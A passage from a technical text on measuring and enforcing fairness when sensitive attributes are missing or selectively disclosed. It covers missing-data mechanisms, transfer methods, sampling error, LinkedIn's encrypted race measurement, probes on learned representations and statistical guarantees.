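Statisticians classify missing data by what determines who is missing. Write R = 1 if a person's attribute is on record.

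- **Missing completely at random:** everyone has the same chance of having a recorded attribute, so P(R = 1 | x, y, A) = P(R = 1). Most benchmark experiments simulate this case.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends on recorded information but not on A itself, so P(R = 1 | x, y, A) = P(R = 1 | x, y). For example, young people might disclose less often than older people, whatever their ethnicity.
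- **Missing not at random:** A still affects the chance of disclosure among people whose other records are identical.

Suppose a lender accepts every customer with a high credit score and rejects the rest. Suppose also that minority customers with low scores are half as likely as everyone else to state their group, perhaps because they expect that stating it will count against them.

| | Customers | Share who disclose | Labelled customers |
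|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, high score | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Majority, low score | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Minority, high score | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Minority, low score | 150 | 30% | 45 |

The lender accepts 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority, a gap of 25 points. Among the labelled customers, it accepts 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so the gap appears to be 10 points. A larger customer base with the same disclosure rates would reduce the sampling error but leave the estimate near 10 points.

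Fairness training on these labels stops before the true gap closes. If the lender accepts one in six low-scoring minority members, the measured gap is zero, but the minority's true acceptance rate is 37.5%, which is 12.5 points below the majority's.

If 30% of low scorers in each group had disclosed, the labels would be missing at random, and the lender could recover the true gap exactly by counting each labelled low scorer twice. But in the table, the lender can see only that 60% of all high scorers and 52% of all low scorers disclosed. Weighting people by the inverse of these rates gives a gap of 9.8 points, which is no improvement.

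Predicting the missing attributes does not help either. The minority makes up 27% of low scorers but only 16% of the low scorers who disclose. An attribute classifier trained on the labelled customers learns the lower figure, and soft labels based on that figure also give a gap of 9.8 points.

Missingness that depends on A does not always bias the measured gap between groups. If half of the majority and a tenth of the minority disclose their group, regardless of score, the labelled members of each group are still a random sample of that group. The lender could learn from census figures that minority members disclose less often, but not whether low scorers are less likely to disclose.

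There is little evidence on who declines to disclose sensitive attributes. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. The respondents "measurably and systematically differ" from the other members, so these labels are not missing completely at random.

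LinkedIn tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which estimate each person's chance of responding. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate, so the company rejected the method. We would expect this calibration problem if disclosure depends on race itself, but a poor model of who responds could also cause it.

### Labels from another population

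Sometimes an organisation has attribute labels only for people it served elsewhere. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston et al., 2019) considers companies entering new markets for health insurance in the United States or mobile-money loans in East Africa. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features changes between the old and new markets but the relationship between features and outcomes does not.

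The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of the old market and 40% of the new one, each of their records from the old market gets a weight of 2, and everyone else's gets a weight of 0.75. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) combined such weights with a fairness term based on features related to the missing attribute. The combination did little better than deleting the related features.

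Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, transfer an attribute classifier instead. Their method, FairDA, works as follows:

1. An encoder and an attribute classifier learn to predict A in the old market. A second classifier tries to tell which market each representation comes from, and the encoder learns to prevent this, so that the attribute classifier should work in both markets.
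2. The attribute classifier predicts A for people in the new market.
3. A second encoder learns the task in the new market, with adversarial debiasing against the predicted attributes.

The proof that this achieves demographic parity relies on the same independence assumption as FairGNN's proof. The analysis also allows the groups' shares to change between markets, but assumes that each group has the same distribution of features in both.

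Under that assumption, we can estimate the new shares by matching averages. Suppose the attribute classifier's average output in the old market is 0.8 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. If its overall average in the new market is 0.4, group 1's share s there satisfies 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.4, so s = 20%.

However, the first step can cause errors when group shares differ between the markets. If the representations have the same distribution in both markets, the attribute classifier assigns the same share of people to group 1 in both. If the true shares are 50% and 20%, its error rates in the two markets must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Reweighting the old records to match the estimated new shares could avoid this problem.

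In Kenfack and colleagues' tests on Adult, FairDA removed less than half of the demographic parity gap. The labelled and unlabelled people came from the same dataset, so we can infer little from the result about transfer to a new population.

Transfer methods could help with selective disclosure under the same assumptions, if we treat people who disclose as the old market and everyone else as the new one. When attributes are missing at random, the relationship between features and A is the same in both populations, so importance weighting can work. When disclosure depends only on the group, FairDA's assumption about features holds. Neither condition holds for the lender, where 40% of minority members who disclose have a high score, compared with 16% of those who do not.

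### How precisely a small sample measures a gap

To measure disparities, Kenfack and colleagues assume that a small set of people with both task and attribute labels is available. Even if these people are a random sample, the estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. The standard error of a demographic parity gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' rates of positive predictions and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled people. The table assumes that the minority makes up 20% of the sample and that both rates are near 30%.

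| Labelled test examples | In the minority | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | ± 10 |
| 2,000 | 400 | ± 5 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | ± 2 |

With 500 labelled people, a measured gap of 4 points could reflect a true gap of zero or of 14 points. The equal opportunity gap is harder to measure because it uses only people with Y = 1. If they make up 30% of each group and the true positive rates are near 80%, the interval is ± 16 points.

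Most of the uncertainty comes from the minority group. Sampling 250 people from each group would narrow the first interval to ±8 points, but the organisation would need some idea of who belongs to which group before asking them.

Small samples also make tuning unreliable. Suppose a model's true gap is zero, and an organisation adjusts one group's decision threshold until the gap among 500 validation examples is also zero. The adjustment corrects for chance differences in the sample, so the true gap afterwards will be about 4 points on average.

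Picking the best of many settings adds another error. If 20 settings all have a true gap of 5 points and their measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be only about half a point. In practice every setting uses the same validation examples, so the errors are correlated and the effect is weaker, but the chosen setting will still tend to look fairer than it is. This applies when choosing penalty weights and the confidence thresholds in methods such as CGL and FairDSR.

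An organisation with 500 labels should compare only a few settings, and measure the final model on people it didn't use for training or tuning. Comparing two models on the same people is usually more precise than measuring either gap alone, because some of the sampling error cancels.

### How LinkedIn measures gaps by race

Since too few members have stated their race, LinkedIn uses predicted probabilities for its fairness measurements. Two teams carry them out together, and neither sees the other's data:

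1. The responsible AI team uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate the probability that each US member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories. It combines these estimates with the survey answers, after randomised response has changed about 5% of the answers.
2. The product team has the results of the AI system being tested. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers with their own keys, in a way that gives the same result in either order. This lets them match records without revealing who the members are.
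3. The product team also encrypts the results, using a scheme that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers without decryption.
4. The responsible AI team computes weighted totals from the encrypted results, and the product team decrypts only these totals.

The soft-label estimate for each group is the weighted total of the results divided by the total of the probabilities. The responsible AI team multiplies both totals by the same random number before sending them, so the product team learns only their ratio. Both teams delete the individual data afterwards.

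To measure sampling error, the system repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples. It reports a disparity if the groups' confidence intervals do not all overlap. Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers, and every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value.

They then measured two systems in use. The first ranks members, and they found no significant evidence that it ranked historically marginalised groups unfairly. For this test they merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, because comparing all six groups would have required much more data. The second recommends items, and the confidence intervals for all six groups overlapped.

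These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem. Two 95% intervals of equal width can overlap even when the difference between the groups is 2.7 times its standard error, which would be significant in an ordinary test. The intervals also do not account for errors in the estimated probabilities, and adding more members would not reduce those errors.

Many LinkedIn members have surnames and locations that reveal little about their race. These members count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gaps between groups towards zero if recommendations also differ by race among people with the same surname and location. LinkedIn can check the race probabilities only against survey respondents, who differ from other members. In that check, leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

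The test population can also differ from the system's users. For the recommendation system, ranking quality in every group was below 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because they had to exclude members outside the United States or in states whose privacy laws restrict such measurements.

### When a probe finds nothing

Organisations that release representations also cannot be sure that a low probe score means the total variation distance d is small, because a probe gives only a lower bound on d and may just be weak.

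Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tried to hide patients' sex in representations of chest X-rays. In an exploratory study with one training run per setting, they compared 51 settings of various methods on diagnosing oedema (fluid in the lungs). They used probes to predict sex from the representations and measured each probe by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under plain training, the best probe reached 0.96.

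One approach added random nonlinear features to the representation and then removed all linearly readable information about sex. Linear probes then scored close to chance, but nonlinear probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91.

Adversarial debiasing also left sex easy to recover with probes across eight strengths of the adversarial loss and five runs. In the results that Parikh and colleagues report in detail, the probes' AUC was about 0.95, although the demographic parity gap of the diagnoses was only 5 to 7 points. An AUC of 0.95 implies that d is at least 0.68, so a hostile vendor could build a classifier with a gap of 68 points on the same representation.

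The MMD and HSIC penalties each hid sex from all the probes in one of five settings, where the representation had only two dimensions. These representations were less useful for diagnosis, as were most representations in this study that hid sex thoroughly.

When only a few hundred people have attribute labels, a probe trained on them may miss patterns that a vendor with more data could find. Parikh and colleagues trained theirs on up to 40,000 images. Testing the probe on so few people also gives an imprecise score. If a probe has a balanced accuracy of 55% on 500 people, 100 of them from the minority, its true score could be anywhere from about 50 to 60%. The lower bound on d is then between zero and about 0.2, and a better probe might raise it further.

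An organisation should therefore try several types of probe, including nonlinear ones, and report how many labels each one used.

### When hiding the attribute creates a gap

Even a representation that hides A completely can lead to unfair decisions. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make errors whenever the groups have different base rates, and Zhao and Gordon prove a bound on these errors.

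Let πₐ be the base rate in group a, rₐ the rate of positive predictions and eₐ the error rate. The prediction rate can differ from the base rate only because of errors, so |rₐ − πₐ| ≤ eₐ. Going from one base rate to the other through the two prediction rates gives

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + (demographic parity gap) + e₁

and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − (demographic parity gap)

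In the first example, 60 of the 100 people in group 0 would repay the bank, and 30 of the 100 in group 1 would. If the bank accepts the best 45 from each group, it rejects 15 people in group 0 who would repay and accepts 15 in group 1 who would default. The two error rates add up to 30 points, which is the minimum. The true positive rates are 75% and 100%, so demographic parity creates an equal opportunity gap of 25 points that a perfect model would not have.

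The bound restricts only the sum of the two groups' error rates, so all the errors can fall on one group. On Adult, the base rates of men and women differ by about 19 points, and women make up a third of the data. An otherwise perfect classifier loses about 6 points of overall accuracy if the errors required by the bound all fall on women, and about 13 if they all fall on men. Training for overall accuracy therefore favours putting the errors on the smaller group.

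Parikh and colleagues calculated the summed error rate in 2,040 evaluations, and none was below the bound. They also tested how hiding the sensitive attribute, A, affects other fairness measures, using a method that gives the groups' representations nearly the same distribution. To increase the difference in base rates, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate, or from women in the X-ray data. The table shows gaps in percentage points. A is race in COMPAS, an area's racial composition in Communities and Crime, and sex in the other datasets.

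| Dataset | Parity gap, plain training | Parity gap, A hidden | Equalized odds gap, plain training | Equalized odds gap, A hidden | Task AUC, plain training | Task AUC, A hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 | 4 | 28 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 30 | 1 | 5 | 31 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | 43 | 5 | 20 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit | 7 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
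| COMPAS | 21 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| X-rays, oedema | 15 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 13 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Hiding A nearly eliminated the parity gaps but widened the equalized odds gaps on four of the five tabular datasets. The equalized odds gap was also large (27 points) on the Dutch data when the researchers left the base rates unchanged.

How often this happens depends on the decision threshold. The table uses thresholds that maximise the difference between the true and false positive rates on validation data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, hiding A still widened the gap on the Dutch data but not on any other dataset. On Adult, the gap fell from 39 points to 6, because the model predicted a high income for very few people.

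On the X-rays, the equalized odds gaps shrank, but the predicted risks became less accurate for each sex. For oedema, the average predicted risk was 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. With plain training, both errors were about 1 point or less. A doctor who relied on these predictions would overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's.

Parikh and colleagues recommend hiding A separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, which corresponds to equalized odds. In their main results, this left equalized odds gaps of 1 to 8 points on every dataset except Communities and Crime, and lowered the task AUC by at most 0.03. However, the appendix's results for individual runs contradict some of these figures. On Adult, the gaps are 41 to 48 points instead of 8. The evidence for this alternative is therefore less certain than that about hiding A altogether.

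Hiding the sensitive attribute A within each class also requires people for whom both A and the task label are known. With 500 such people, a 20% minority and a 30% base rate, only about 30 are minority members with a positive label. Hiding A within each class can also remove useful information. If sick patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, making the groups look alike obscures how severe each case is.

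Matching representations within each class can still work when base rates change. If the features of each group's positive and negative examples stay the same, the representations continue to match, whereas those matched only overall do not. In one experiment, the overall approach had a demographic parity gap of 2 points when base rates were equal and 19 points when they were far apart. With the class-by-class approach, the equalized odds gap changed only from 5 to 3 points. An organisation that moves into a new market should therefore not expect demographic parity to carry over.

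### How many labels a guarantee needs

Luo and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead of a single probe score. The user of their method, FRG, chooses a limit ε on the demographic parity gap and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, FRG does not return a representation that would let a classifier exceed ε.

FRG measures an adversary's gap on held-out people, using pairs with one member from each group. If the confidence interval for that gap extends beyond ε, FRG returns no encoder. It does not test another encoder on the same people, because with repeated attempts one would eventually pass by chance.

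With δ = 10%, FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials on three datasets, even when a classifier was trained to predict A. Most of the other methods exceeded the limit more often. But these tests used the true value of A for every example, and FRG still performed poorly under strict limits. On Adult, with a limit of 3.5 points and δ = 1%, it either found no solution or returned representations from which a classifier predicted income with an AUC of at most 0.59.

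The guarantee also requires the adversary with the largest possible gap, which is not necessarily the most accurate one. In the earlier example with three codes, if group 0 makes up only 20% of the population, the most accurate guess for every code is group 1. An adversary that always guesses group 1 has a gap of zero, even though d is 0.3. Luo and colleagues prove that the adversary with the largest gap is the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with A. In practice they use ordinary training, which they found sufficient in their experiments.

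The number of labels the fairness test needs depends on the number of pairs. Luo and colleagues used 60% of Adult's 41,000 records for training and held out a tenth of these for the test. That gives about 2,460 people, including about 820 women, so there are about 820 pairs. If the adversary's guesses are evenly split, the margin of error at δ = 10% is 4 points. With the same proportions, a label ratio of 10% leaves 82 pairs and a margin of 13 points, and a ratio of 1% leaves 8 pairs and a margin of 47 points.

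The margin shrinks if the adversary makes the same guess for nearly everyone. An organisation could also set aside a larger share of its labels for the test, but that would leave fewer for the encoder and the adversary to learn from. With only 8 pairs, the method's assumption that the average is normally distributed would also be doubtful.

More labels cannot correct for selective disclosure. The guarantee assumes the people tested come from the same population the model will later serve, and Luo and colleagues leave changes in features or sensitive attributes to future work. If the lender had a hundred times as many customers and released only whether each score is high or low, the test could certify a gap below 12 points when the true gap is 25.
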